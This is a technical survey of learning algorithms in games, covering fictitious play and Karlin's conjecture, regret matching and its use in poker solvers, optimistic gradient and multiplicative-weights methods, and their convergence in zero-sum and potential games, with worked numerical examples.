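In fictitious play, each player picks the best reply to the average of the opponent's past strategies. This is follow the leader used by both players, and it is the limit of MWU as η goes to infinity. George Brown proposed it around 1950 as a way to solve games. According to *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005), the players in Brown's version update their beliefs in turn, whereas modern authors usually have them update simultaneously.

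The table starts from the running example and breaks ties in favour of heads. In matching pennies, the row player's total payoff from tails is always the negative of the total from heads, so one total per player is enough.

| Round | Row player | Column player | Row's total from heads | Column's total from tails | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads with probability 0.6 | even mix | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
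| 2 | heads | tails | −1 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| 3 | tails | tails | −2 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 4 | tails | tails | −3 | −0.8 | 0.95 |
| 5 | tails | heads | −2 | −1.8 | 0.76 |
| 6 | tails | heads | −1 | −2.8 | 0.63 |
| 7 | tails | heads | 0 | −3.8 | 0.54 |
| 8 | heads | heads | 1 | −2.8 | 0.48 |

From round 2 on, both players use pure strategies, so the gap of the current strategies is always 2. The gap of the averages is the sum of the two totals' absolute values, divided by the number of rounds T. That sum stays constant while both players repeat their actions. It rises by at most 2 when one of the totals passes through zero, and by 4 over a full circuit. The number of rounds in a circuit is about four times the current sum, so the circuits get longer and the sum grows only like √T. The gap of the averages is therefore about 1.4/√T, or 0.014 after 10,000 rounds.

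The growth comes entirely from overshooting at the turns. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, a 2026 paper on variants of fictitious play, credits Christopher Harris with a 1998 proof that the continuous-time version converges at rate 1/T.

### Robinson's proof and Karlin's conjecture

The regret argument doesn't apply here, because follow the leader can have regret that grows in proportion to T against some opponents. A proof must use the fact that the opponent follows the same rule. Robinson (1951) gives such a proof in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, removing actions one at a time. If every action is a best reply at some point in a stretch of s rounds, no total can be far ahead of the others at the end, because each total changes by a limited amount per round. If some action is never a best reply, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds.

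Robinson gave no convergence rate, but Daskalakis and Pan (2014) note in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that her proof implies a gap of order T^(−1/(m+n−2)) after T rounds when the players have m and n actions. With 10 actions each, this is T^(−1/18), so halving the bound takes 262,144 times as many rounds.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at rate T^(−1/2) in every game. Daskalakis and Pan refuted the version that allows any choice between tied best replies. In their game, both players pick one of n actions, and the row player wins 1 if the picks match. Under some tie-breaking rules, the gap shrinks only like T^(−1/n).

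With three actions, the construction repeats a loop. At the start of each loop, the row player has used all three actions equally often, and the column player has used the third action most often.

1. The row player keeps playing the third action, to match the column player's favourite. The column player, who wants to avoid a match, plays the other two until the column player's three counts are level.
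2. The ties now allow both players to use only the first two actions until the row player's counts are level again. Meanwhile they go through a run of the two-action game, which behaves like matching pennies.

If the gap times the number of rounds is G at the start of a loop, the loop takes on the order of G rounds and increases G by on the order of √G. Over T rounds, G therefore grows like T^(2/3), and the gap shrinks like T^(−1/3). Each additional action adds another layer of the same kind.

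The tie-breaking is essential. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves Karlin's rate for the same games when each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The result covers every payoff matrix with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. As in matching pennies, this is because G rises by at most a constant over each pair of phases, and each pair lasts at least as many rounds as the current value of G. John Lazarsfeld and three co-authors proved the same rate in 2025 for generalised rock-paper-scissors games, provided both players start alike and share a tie-breaking rule.

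These results left open whether Karlin's conjecture about fictitious play holds without contrived ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that it does not, using a game with 10 actions per player in which the gap shrinks only like T^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round.

Wang's game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play rotates among them. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, both players choose the same action every round, in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The highest total payoff grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so it grows fastest at the start. In Wang's game, payoffs from one copy shift the totals in the other two, so each visit to a copy raises the highest total about as much as a fresh start would. Visit k takes on the order of k² rounds and raises the highest total by about k. After k visits the total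 is about k² and the number of rounds about k³, which gives the rate T^(−1/3). From Wang's formulas, the gap after a million rounds is about 0.004, compared with 0.0013 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) nest this trick repeatedly in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like T^(−1/k), again with no ties after a prescribed first move. The game has 11 actions per player for k = 3, 20 for k = 4 and 76 for k = 8. So no single exponent gives a convergence rate that holds for all zero-sum games, and Karlin's conjecture is false in both forms. They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean.

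In the new games with n actions, the exponent decreases roughly as 1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows it to decrease as 1/(2n). Nobody knows which is closer to the worst case without ties. It is also unclear which general property of a game guarantees Karlin's rate.

The averages may also fail to converge to a single point even when the gap converges. In games with many equilibria, they can keep moving among the equilibria, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* gives examples where this happens under every tie-breaking rule.

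### Fictitious play with a forecast

Optimistic fictitious play counts the latest payoff vector twice when choosing the action with the best total, just as OMWU does. In the running example, the first two rounds are the same as before. The players then cycle forever through (tails, tails), (tails, heads), (heads, heads) and (heads, tails). The sum of the two totals' absolute values never exceeds 2.2, so the gap of the averages after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.00022, about 60 times smaller than without the forecast.

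Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove in *Optimism Without Regularization* that, under optimistic fictitious play, the sum of the players' regrets stays bounded in every two-by-two zero-sum game with a unique interior equilibrium, whatever the tie-breaking rule. This was not obvious, because the standard proofs for OMWU need an upper limit on the step size, and fictitious play corresponds to an unlimited step. Regret also stayed flat over 10,000 rounds in their simulations with 15 actions per player, but the proof covers only two actions. Having the players take turns doesn't give fictitious play the same improvement, as their result on matching pennies showed earlier.

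### Regret matching

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000. Let r_i be a player's summed regret for action i, which is the total that action i would have earned minus the total that the player did earn. The next strategy is

x_i = max(r_i, 0) / Σ_j max(r_j, 0)

If no regret is positive, the player may play any strategy. Oskari Tammelin's variant RM+ replaces each negative r_i with zero after every round. The table shows both rules from the usual start. The row player has no positive regret after round 1, and we assume it keeps p = 0.6.

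| Round | p, regret matching | q, regret matching | p, RM+ | q, RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |

Plain regret matching and RM+ both react much more strongly than MWU with η = 0.1, which barely moves q after the first round. They diverge in round 5. By then heads has become the better action for the row player, but under plain regret matching the summed regret for heads is still −1.3 because of earlier losses. RM+ has discarded those losses, so the player returns to heads at once. OGDA similarly discards overshoot at the edge of the simplex.

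If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no action's cumulative regret exceeds √(nT) after T rounds. To prove this, let g be the vector of one round's regrets, with entries u_i − x·u. The average of these entries under x is zero, and x is proportional to the positive part of r, so that positive part is perpendicular to g. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round increases the squared length of the positive part by at most the squared length of g, which is at most n. After T rounds the squared length is at most nT, and no single regret can exceed the length. The same argument works for RM+, because raising negative regrets to zero means the stored values are never below the true regrets.

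Regret matching has a worse regret bound than MWU. Its bound grows with √n, where n is the number of actions, while the bound for MWU grows with √(ln n). Over 10,000 rounds, the bound for regret matching is 316 with 10 actions and 3,162 with 1,000 actions, compared with 107 and 186 for MWU.

### Why poker programs use it

The poker programs run a separate learner at each decision point, such as holding a pair of nines and facing a raise. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced this method, called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in 2007. Each learner compares actions by what they would earn if the player continued with the current strategy afterwards, weighted by the probability that the opponent's strategy and the deal lead to that point. The method is called "counterfactual" because the weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, as if the player had tried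 to reach that point. The player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate points, so any no-regret rule can serve as the learner.

The weights explain the choice of regret matching. If the opponent and the cards lead to one decision point a thousand times less often than to another, the payoffs at the first are about a thousand times smaller, and MWU with the same η would take about a thousand times as many rounds to make the same shift. Under regret matching, multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant multiplies every regret by that constant and leaves the strategy unchanged, so there is no step size to tune at each of what may be billions of decision points.

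Scale invariance is probably not the only reason. Nguyen and colleagues cite comparisons in which CFR with regret matching clearly beats optimistic mirror descent on benchmark games, even though optimistic mirror descent has better guarantees. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) suggests that the large, abrupt moves in the table above are part of the advantage, since versions that smooth them out are slower in practice.

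### Does the current strategy converge?

Solvers could skip averaging if the current strategy were good enough to use. In the computation behind the poker program Cepheus, the final strategy was better than the average strategy. This is not guaranteed in general. In *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, Lee, Kroer and Luo prove that CFR's current strategies diverge in rock-paper-scissors from some starting points.

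Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran RM+ on this game, whose entries are what the row player pays:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The game's equilibrium is unique and uses every action. After 100,000 rounds, the gap of the current strategies was of order 0.1 under RM+, under RM+ with alternating players, and under predictive RM+, which adds the latest round's regrets once more before computing the strategy. Only predictive RM+ with alternating players converged. RM+ provably converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game must be pure.

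In *Regret Matching+*, Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to instability. A new regret of 1 on the second action hardly changes a player's mix if the accumulated regrets are (100, 100), but it moves almost all the probability to that action if they are (0.01, 0). The length of the regret vector thus acts as the inverse of a step size. Under predictive RM+ the vector can shrink, so the player's mix can change abruptly and become harder for the opponent to forecast. The paper proposes either restarting the rule when the regrets get too small or keeping the vector away from zero. With forecasts, either change keeps the sum of the players' regrets bounded, so average play converges at the rate 1/T.

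Cai and colleagues proved in the same 2023 work that two stabilised versions of regret matching, one with forecasts and one with a trial step, converge to a single equilibrium. The smallest gap reached in T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/2). If the players also restart whenever the distance between successive strategies has halved, the last iterate converges linearly. Unlike plain regret matching, both versions need a step size, which must be small enough for the game's payoffs.

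Zhang and colleagues found a remedy without one. Before computing the strategy, a player adds the forecast to the regrets, then subtracts the same number from every entry so that the result has the same length as the regret vector. If the regrets are (3, 4) and the forecast is (2, 0), the sum is (5, 4). Subtracting 1 gives (4, 3), which has length 5, as (3, 4) does, and the player moves from a 3:4 mix to a 4:3 mix. After the round, only the error in the forecast changes the regrets, and this change never shortens the vector. Average play then converges at the rate 1/T, and the gap of the best round shrinks at the rate T^(−1/2).

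The last iterate also converged linearly in their simulations, and *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) explains why. As the forecasts improve, the regret vector stops growing, so the step size settles at a positive value. The strategies then converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum game. Near a unique equilibrium, they converge linearly if the limiting step size is below a threshold. It was below the threshold in all 184 random games where the limit could be measured.

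That version looks up payoffs twice per round. A sequel, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026), treats the version that looks them up once and uses the last payoffs as the forecast. In units set by the payoffs, the threshold is 1/√3 for simultaneous play and 2/3 for alternating play. OMWU also stops converging at 1/√3 in matching pennies. Without tuning, the rule's median speed was 72% of that of OGDA with a hand-tuned step.

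Nguyen and colleagues instead halve the forecast and let the players alternate. Average play converges at the rate 1/T, and the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium. Alternation matters, because they construct a game in which the gap stays above a positive constant when players use the same rule but move simultaneously. On 15 sequential games, play usually reached a given accuracy sooner with the halved forecast than with the full one.

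| Rule | Gap of average play | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| RM+ | T^(−1/2) | can fail to converge |
| Predictive RM+, simultaneous | T^(−1/2) | can fail to converge |
| Predictive RM+, alternating | no proof | converges in tests, no proof |
| Stabilised versions (Farina; Cai) | 1/T | converges, linearly with restarts |
| Length-preserving version (Zhang; Li and Huang) | 1/T | converges, linearly under a condition |
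| Half forecast, alternating (Nguyen) | 1/T | converges, no rate |

The usual regret argument fails for the rule in the third row, which is awkward because the solver in Obscuro, the chess program mentioned earlier, uses that rule. When players take turns updating, their regrets are computed from different pairs of strategies, so their payoffs no longer cancel when the regrets are added.

### Hard and soft responses to the past

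Fictitious play, regret matching and MWU can all choose actions using the same summed regrets. The table shows the probability each assigns to the first of two actions.

| Summed regrets | Fictitious play | Regret matching | MWU, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 30 and 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 301 and 299 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Fictitious play depends only on which action has the highest cumulative payoff, regret matching on the ratios of the positive regrets, and MWU on the differences between regrets. Regret matching therefore changes the strategy in smaller steps as positive regrets build up, while MWU does so only if the player reduces η.

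Neither fictitious play nor regret matching updates the strategy directly along the payoff gradient, but RM+ is close to doing so. It adds g to the regrets and sets negative entries to zero, which is a projected gradient step on the regret vector, then divides by the sum to get a strategy. Zhang and colleagues built an optimistic gradient method that adapts its step size in a similar way, and it performed about as well as their regret-matching rule on most benchmarks.

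Both rules also avoid the false rest points of MWU. If the players stay at a corner where some unused action would earn more, the total that action would have earned grows every round relative to what the player has earned. Under fictitious play the action eventually becomes the best reply, and under regret matching its regret turns positive, so the player starts to use it even if its probability was exactly zero.

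## How do gradient methods behave in the same games?

With very small steps, gradient play circles an interior equilibrium of a zero-sum game, as MWU does. With steps of practical size, it spirals outwards until it reaches the edge, where some probability is exactly zero, whereas MWU only approaches the edge. This difference matters most when the players add a forecast to their updates. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) then converges at a rate that holds for every game of a given size, but optimistic MWU (OMWU) has no such rate.

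### Tiny steps in two-by-two games

Singh and colleagues worked out every path that gradient play can take in a two-by-two game when the steps are vanishingly small. Let p and q again be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first action. Write u for A11 + A22 − A12 − A21, and u' for the same combination of the column player's payoffs. If neither is zero, then inside the square of valid strategies

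dp/dt = u(q − q*)
dq/dt = u'(p − p*)

where (p*, q*) is the centre, the point where both gradients are zero. The sign of the product uu' decides the shape of the paths.

If uu' is negative, the paths are ellipses around the centre, because |u'|(p − p*)² + |u|(q − q*)² never changes. In a zero-sum game u' = −u, so the ellipses are circles. The running example follows a circle of radius 0.1 through (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). The point (0.9, 0.9) is 0.57 from the centre, so the circle through it doesn't fit in the square. From there p rises to 1 and stays there while q falls to 0.5. Then the players follow the circle of radius 0.5 forever. In general, players who hit an edge end up on the largest ellipse that fits in the square.

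The centre can also lie outside the square. If the row player in matching pennies receives a bonus of 3 for showing heads, the centre moves to q* = −1/4. The players then go to the only equilibrium, the corner where the row player always shows heads and the column player always shows tails.

If uu' is positive, the centre is a saddle, which paths approach along one line and leave along another. In the coordination game, p − q shrinks exponentially while p + q − 1 grows exponentially. Players who start at (0.6, 0.5), where p + q − 1 = 0.1, both end up always showing heads, and players who start at (0.4, 0.5) both end up always showing tails. Only players who start on the line p + q = 1 converge to the centre. In the prisoner's dilemma the saddle is at (−1, −1), and the whole square lies on the side that leads to mutual defection.

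If uu' is zero, at least one player's gradient doesn't depend on the opponent. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector earns 4, both gradients are −1 everywhere. If the row player starts out cooperating with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.5, the column player stops cooperating after 0.5 units of time and the row player after 0.6. If only u is zero, the row player moves to an edge at constant speed. Once the row player is there, the column player's gradient is constant too, so the column player also moves to an edge.

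In all of these cases, each player's average payoff approaches what that player earns at some Nash equilibrium. When the strategies converge, this follows because linearity lets them converge only to an equilibrium. When they move on an ellipse, p − p* and q − q* are a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. The row player's payoff equals the payoff at the centre plus a multiple of each deviation and a multiple of their product. A cosine, a sine and their product all average to zero over a full circuit, so the average payoff equals the payoff at the centre. In the running example, the row player loses up to 0.02 a round during one quarter of the circuit and wins it back during the next.

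The theorem holds for general-sum games, but only with infinitesimal steps. For finite steps that shrink like k^(−2/3) in round k, Singh and colleagues only sketch a proof. This schedule is sensible because the outward drift in each round is proportional to the square of the step, and these squares have a finite sum.

### Real steps, and how to match them

In matching pennies, a projected gradient step changes p by η(2q − 1) and q by −η(2p − 1). This move is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to (p, q), so the squared distance (p − 1/2)² + (q − 1/2)² grows by a factor of 1 + 4η² each round. Singh and colleagues differentiate with respect to p alone and treat the probability of tails as 1 − p, which doubles the gradient. Their step of size s therefore equals a projected step with η = 2s, and the factor becomes 1 + 16s².

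Near the centre, MWU changes p by half as much as gradient play with the same η. MWU with η = 0.1 therefore matches gradient play with η = 0.05, or s = 0.025. The table compares the two rules with equal steps and with matched steps. Its last row is for a player who earns 0.4 less from heads than from tails.

| | MWU, η = 0.1 | Gradient play, η = 0.05 | Gradient play, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of squared distance per round, near the centre | 1% | 1% | 4% |
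| Rounds per circuit, near the centre | 63 | 63 | 32 |
| Rounds from (0.6, 0.5) to the edge | never arrives | about 330 | about 86 |
| Change in p at p = 0.99 | −0.0004 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Near the centre, gradient play appears four times as unstable as MWU at η = 0.1 only because the two rules scale η differently. No single conversion between the two step sizes works everywhere, since steps that match at p = 0.5 differ by a factor of 25 at p = 0.99. The conversion also depends on the number of actions. Near an even mix of n actions, MWU moves 1/n as far as gradient play with the same η.

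At the edge of the strategy space, the players' behaviour depends on whether they discard the overshoot, as in gradient play, or keep it in a running total of payoffs, as in follow the regularised leader with the squared distance. In matching pennies with small steps, gradient play settles into a loop close to the circle of radius 0.5, because the strategies drift outward to the edges and the projection removes any overshoot. With follow the regularised leader, the strategies spend longer and longer in the corners.

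### Low regret with fixed steps

Most proven results about fixed step sizes concern the running-total version, which researchers also call gradient descent. For a fixed step size η, the general bound allows regret to grow like ηT. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved that regret grows only like √T in two-by-two zero-sum games with a unique, interior equilibrium. Their result holds for any fixed step size, and the players don't need to know T.

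The proof uses the outward drift. After finitely many rounds, at least one player is always using a pure strategy, and play moves from corner to corner. While both players stay pure, an energy that depends on their running totals stays constant. Each move to the next corner raises this energy by roughly a fixed amount, and the time spent in a corner is proportional to the energy. Reaching the k-th corner therefore takes on the order of k² rounds. Since each move adds only a bounded amount of regret, regret after T rounds is of order √T.

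Fictitious play follows the same pattern, and in matching pennies the constants are the same too. By a rough calculation, each change of corner adds about η to the energy E and takes about E/η rounds, so E grows like η√(2T). The gap of the average strategies is about E/(ηT), so the step size cancels and the gap is about 1.4/√T for large T. The same estimate holds for fictitious play and MWU.

Bailey and Piliouras also show that regret can grow at the √T rate. In matching pennies with η = 1, they track the strategies exactly from one starting point and find this growth in the first player's regret.

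The main result for larger games comes from *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025), which studies generalised rock-paper-scissors. In this game, n actions form a ring, and each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other. Both players start with the same strategy and use the same rule, so they play the same strategy in every round. For almost every start, the running-total version has regret of order √T if the fixed step is large enough.

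A large step helps because it makes the rule behave like fictitious play. The projection puts all the probability on the action with the highest total payoff once η times its lead over the next best action exceeds 1. Suppose both players start with rock, paper and scissors at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and η = 5. Paper earns 0.3 and rock, the next best, earns −0.1. Multiplying the lead of 0.4 by η gives 2, so both players switch entirely to paper. They next play scissors for two rounds, a mix of 75% rock and 25% scissors for one round, and then rock. Fictitious play goes through the actions in the same order but never mixes them.

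A large step makes the proof easier, which is somewhat surprising because large steps often lead to chaos in other games. In the simulations by Lazarsfeld and colleagues, large fixed steps also gave lower regret than steps of order 1/√T. For smaller fixed steps in games with more than two actions, they prove only that the strategies stay on the boundary once the energy passes a certain level. Whether regret still grows like √T in this case is an open question.

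### Extragradient and OGDA

Two old methods make the strategies spiral inward instead of outward. In one, the extragradient method (Korpelevich, 1976), each player takes a trial gradient step, finds the payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy, then uses those payoffs to step from the original position. In the running example with η = 0.1, the trial step takes q to 0.48 and leaves p at 0.6. Against q = 0.48, tails is slightly better for the row player, so the real step takes p to 0.596 and q to 0.48. The squared distance from equilibrium falls from 0.0100 to 0.0096, whereas a plain gradient step would raise it to 0.0104.

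Extragradient needs two sets of payoffs per round, and its regret against an arbitrary opponent can grow in proportion to T. Popov's 1980 method, now known as OGDA, avoids both problems by reusing the previous round's payoffs for the trial step. Each player keeps a base strategy, adds η times the last payoff vector to it, plays the projection of the result, and then updates the base with the new payoff vector. Away from the edges, this is gradient play with the same forecast as OMWU, 2u_t − u_{t−1}. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the squared distance to it shrinks by a fraction of about 4η² per round, so OGDA with η = 0.05 and OMWU with η = 0.1 converge equally fast there.

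Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate for OGDA in every finite zero-sum game, whereas their linear rate for OMWU needed a unique equilibrium. The proof for OGDA needs a constant C > 0 such that, from any strategies, some change of strategies gains at least C times the distance to the nearest equilibrium for each unit the players move.

Finite zero-sum games have such a constant. The duality gap is the largest of finitely many linear functions and is zero only at equilibria, so it rises away from them with at least some positive slope. Switching both players to their best replies gains the whole gap and moves a distance of at most 2, so C can be half that slope. The argument relies on the flat sides of the set of mixed strategies. Wei and colleagues construct a bilinear game on a curved set where OGDA's squared distance to equilibrium shrinks no faster than 1/t².

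The constant C can be very small. In the game that delays OMWU, with δ = 0.01, the only profitable change at the point p = 1, q = 0.08 gains 0.007 per unit moved. The equilibrium is 0.59 away, so C is at most about 0.012. With the largest step the theorem allows, the bound on the squared distance then takes about two million rounds to halve.

Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, prove a bound without such a constant. With a fixed step, the gap of the current strategies after T rounds is of order T^(−1/2) for both methods, and the bound depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Noah Golowich and co-authors had already proved that neither method can achieve a better rate on bilinear problems in general. In a particular game, the linear rate eventually gives a smaller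 gap, though possibly only after a number of rounds that is exponential in the number of actions.

The hard part of the proof was finding a quantity that never increases, because the gap can rise from one round to the next, even in simple bilinear games. The proof instead uses the length of the players' gradients after removing any part that points out of the set of valid strategies. In matching pennies at (0.6, 0.5), this length is 0.283, and the extragradient step above reduces it to 0.277. It is zero at an equilibrium, such as a corner where every gradient points outwards. The researchers first proved that it never rises under extragradient with a polynomial identity of degree eight in 27 variables, which they found by computer search and later simplified. For OGDA, a slightly modified quantity never rises.

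Cai and colleagues note in their 2025 work on average and last iterates that adding a gradually fading pull towards the starting point improves the convergence rate of both methods to 1/T. No method that uses only payoff vectors can beat this rate in general.

### Why projection helps

According to Orabona, the players must be close to an equilibrium when OGDA slows down, but they may only be close to the boundary of the strategy space when OMWU slows down.

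This leads to a short proof of a weaker result, which Farina credits to Ioannis Anagnostides and co-authors. Under OGDA, the sum of the squared movements over all rounds is bounded, so at least one of the first T rounds has a movement of order T^(−1/2). A small movement implies a small gap for OGDA, so the best round so far has a gap of order T^(−1/2). The proof does not carry over to OMWU, where a small movement need not imply a small gap.

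In the game that delays OMWU, with δ = 0.01, the players run OGDA with η = 0.1 from even mixes. As under OMWU, q falls and p rises. After about 35 rounds, p reaches exactly 1 and stops. Column 1 is now better for the column player, but only by 0.01, so q climbs by 0.0005 a round and takes about 950 rounds to reach 0.495. Row 2 then becomes the better row, and p starts to fall at once because the row player has no stored lead to undo. The players spiral in to the equilibrium, and the gap stays at about 0.01 or less from round 35 onwards. Under OMWU, the row player took roughly another 2,500 rounds to reverse, and the gap rose to 0.42. With η = 0.05, q takes twice as long to climb under OGDA, but p reverses just as promptly.

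Projection also lets the probability of a bad action reach exactly zero after finitely many rounds, and the action then adds no further loss. If it later becomes good, its probability starts to rise immediately, however long it was at zero.

The 2024 paper by Cai and colleagues connects this to poker programs. Regret matching corresponds to follow the regularised leader, while RM+ takes projected gradient steps on the regrets. The two have similar guarantees, but RM+ performs far better in large games. According to two auction results the paper cites, learners such as MWU, which strongly favour the action with the best average so far, can be exploited when they bid in first-price auctions, but gradient descent does not have this weakness.

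### Comparing the rules

Gradient methods recover faster, but their regret bounds depend more strongly on the number of actions. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tuned step size, the standard regret bound for gradient play is √(nT)/2, half the bound for regret matching. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1,581, compared with 186 for MWU.

The optimistic versions differ in the same way. Farina's bound on the sum of the players' regrets under OGDA is four times the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. After subtracting 1/2 from every payoff, that singular value can be as large as n/2. With 1,000 actions each, the gap of average play after T rounds is then at most 2,000/T, compared with about 56/T for OMWU with η = 1/4. Only unusually structured matrices reach that worst case, such as matching pennies with 500 copies of each action. For a random matrix, the largest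 singular value grows only like √n.

Bounds of this kind give little information about the last iterate. Wei and colleagues ran both optimistic rules on a random game with 32 actions per player, trying several step sizes for each. Both converged linearly, and OGDA was faster. OMWU worked with steps up to about 11, far larger than the theory allows. This roughly matches the conversion for n actions, since 11/32 is about 0.34.

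The next table covers zero-sum games. The last column shows how the bound for average play grows with the number of actions n.

| Rule | Rest points | Average play | Round by round | Last-iterate rate | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | Nash equilibria | T^(−1/2), tuned step | spirals out to the edge if the equilibrium is interior | none | √n |
| MWU | Nash equilibria and others on the boundary | T^(−1/2), tuned step | spirals out towards the edge if the equilibrium is interior | none | √(ln n) |
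| OGDA | Nash equilibria | 1/T | converges | T^(−1/2) in every game; linear, with a constant that depends on the game | n at worst |
| OMWU | same as MWU | 1/T | converges | no uniform rate; linear if the equilibrium is unique | ln n |
| Fictitious play | pure Nash equilibria | converges, but no single exponent holds for all games | jumps between pure strategies | none | the exponent itself can get worse |
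| Regret matching | Nash equilibria | T^(−1/2) | can fail to converge | none, though newer versions converge | √n |

Of the six methods, OGDA is best when the current strategy itself has to be good and the game has a moderate number of actions. When the number of actions is very large, OMWU is better if its average strategy is enough. Players who need a good strategy in every round can play that running average.

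Against an opponent who may not be learning, MWU and OMWU have the smallest regret bounds when there are many actions. Fictitious play and extragradient are poor choices against such an opponent because their regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds. Regret matching, usually as RM+, suits large sequential games, where tuning a step size for every decision point is impractical. Plain gradient play is rarely the best solver, but it is a reasonable model of agents who adjust their behaviour gradually.

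## What happens when the game is not zero-sum?

When the players share a goal, multiplicative weights with small steps increases their shared payoff and usually settles on a pure equilibrium. Large steps can bring back cycles and even chaos, and the forecast that stabilises play in zero-sum games makes it less stable here. In most games the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed, and no simple rule finds an equilibrium in all such games.

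### Climbing a shared payoff

In the coordination game, both players want the coins to match. Suppose play starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, with η = 0.1. In the first round, the row player keeps p at 0.6, as in matching pennies, but the column player earns 0.2 from heads and −0.2 from tails in this game, and so moves to q = 0.51. The shared payoff (2p − 1)(2q − 1) rises from 0 to 0.004. After about 40 rounds, both players show heads with probability about 0.99.

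A short argument covers every two-player game in which both players have the same payoff matrix A. Let Δx and Δy be the changes in the strategies over one round. The shared payoff changes by

Δx'Ay + x'AΔy + Δx'AΔy

The first term is what the row player's move would gain if the column player's strategy stayed fixed. Under MWU it equals the sum of the KL divergences between the old and new strategies in both directions, divided by η. This is at least |Δx|²/η, where |Δx| is the sum of the absolute changes in the row player's probabilities. The second term is at least |Δy|²/η for the same reason. The last term is the effect of both players moving at once. It can be negative, but its size is at most c|Δx||Δy|, where c is the largest absolute payoff. The first two terms therefore outweigh it whenever η is below 2/c, so the shared payoff rises in every round in which either player's strategy changes.

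In the coordination game, c = 1, so every step size below 2 works. If the players take turns, the last term disappears, and the payoff never falls, whatever the step size.

The payoff cannot rise forever, so the moves shrink to zero and play approaches the rest points. If those are isolated, play converges to one of them, which must be a Nash equilibrium if the players started at interior strategies. The same reasoning applies to potential games, where a function called the potential changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player deviates. The players' payoffs need not be equal in these games. The prisoner's dilemma is one example, although increasing its potential leads to mutual defection.

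The equilibrium is usually pure because the potential is linear in each player's own strategy, so it has no isolated local maximum at interior strategies. In the coordination game, the even mix is a saddle, as under gradient play. Near it, each round multiplies the sum of the players' log-odds by about 1 + η and their difference by about 1 − η.

### What large steps do

Congestion games are potential games in which players choose among resources, such as roads, whose cost rises as more players use them. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares ordinary MWU, with η = ln(1/(1 − ε)), to the linear version, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost.

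For the linear version, they prove that the expected potential, which here measures cost, falls in every round until the players' strategies stop changing. The result holds for any number of players, each with their own ε, as long as the update factors stay positive. The proof uses an inequality for polynomials that also underlies the standard method for fitting hidden Markov models.

Ordinary MWU behaves differently in their smallest example, where two players choose between two equal routes and the cost of a route is half the number of players on it. Suppose both choose route 1 with probability x, and ε = 1 − e^(−10), so that η = 10. The linear rule brings both players almost exactly to an even mix in one round. Ordinary MWU overshoots, and from almost every x it ends up alternating between about 0.145 and 0.855, because both players shift together from the more crowded route to the other.

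In *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues find the thresholds for two players choosing between two routes, each with a cost proportional to its load. Let k be η times the change in the cost difference between the routes when the opponent switches routes, and let b be the probability of route 1 at the mixed equilibrium. The table assumes that both players start with the same strategy.

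| Routes | Size of k | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (b = 1/2) | up to 8 | converges to the even mix |
| Equal (b = 1/2) | above 8 | alternates between two points, from almost every start |
| Unequal | above 2/(b(1 − b)) | the mixed equilibrium repels nearby play |
| Unequal | above a threshold that depends on b | cycles of every length, and chaos |

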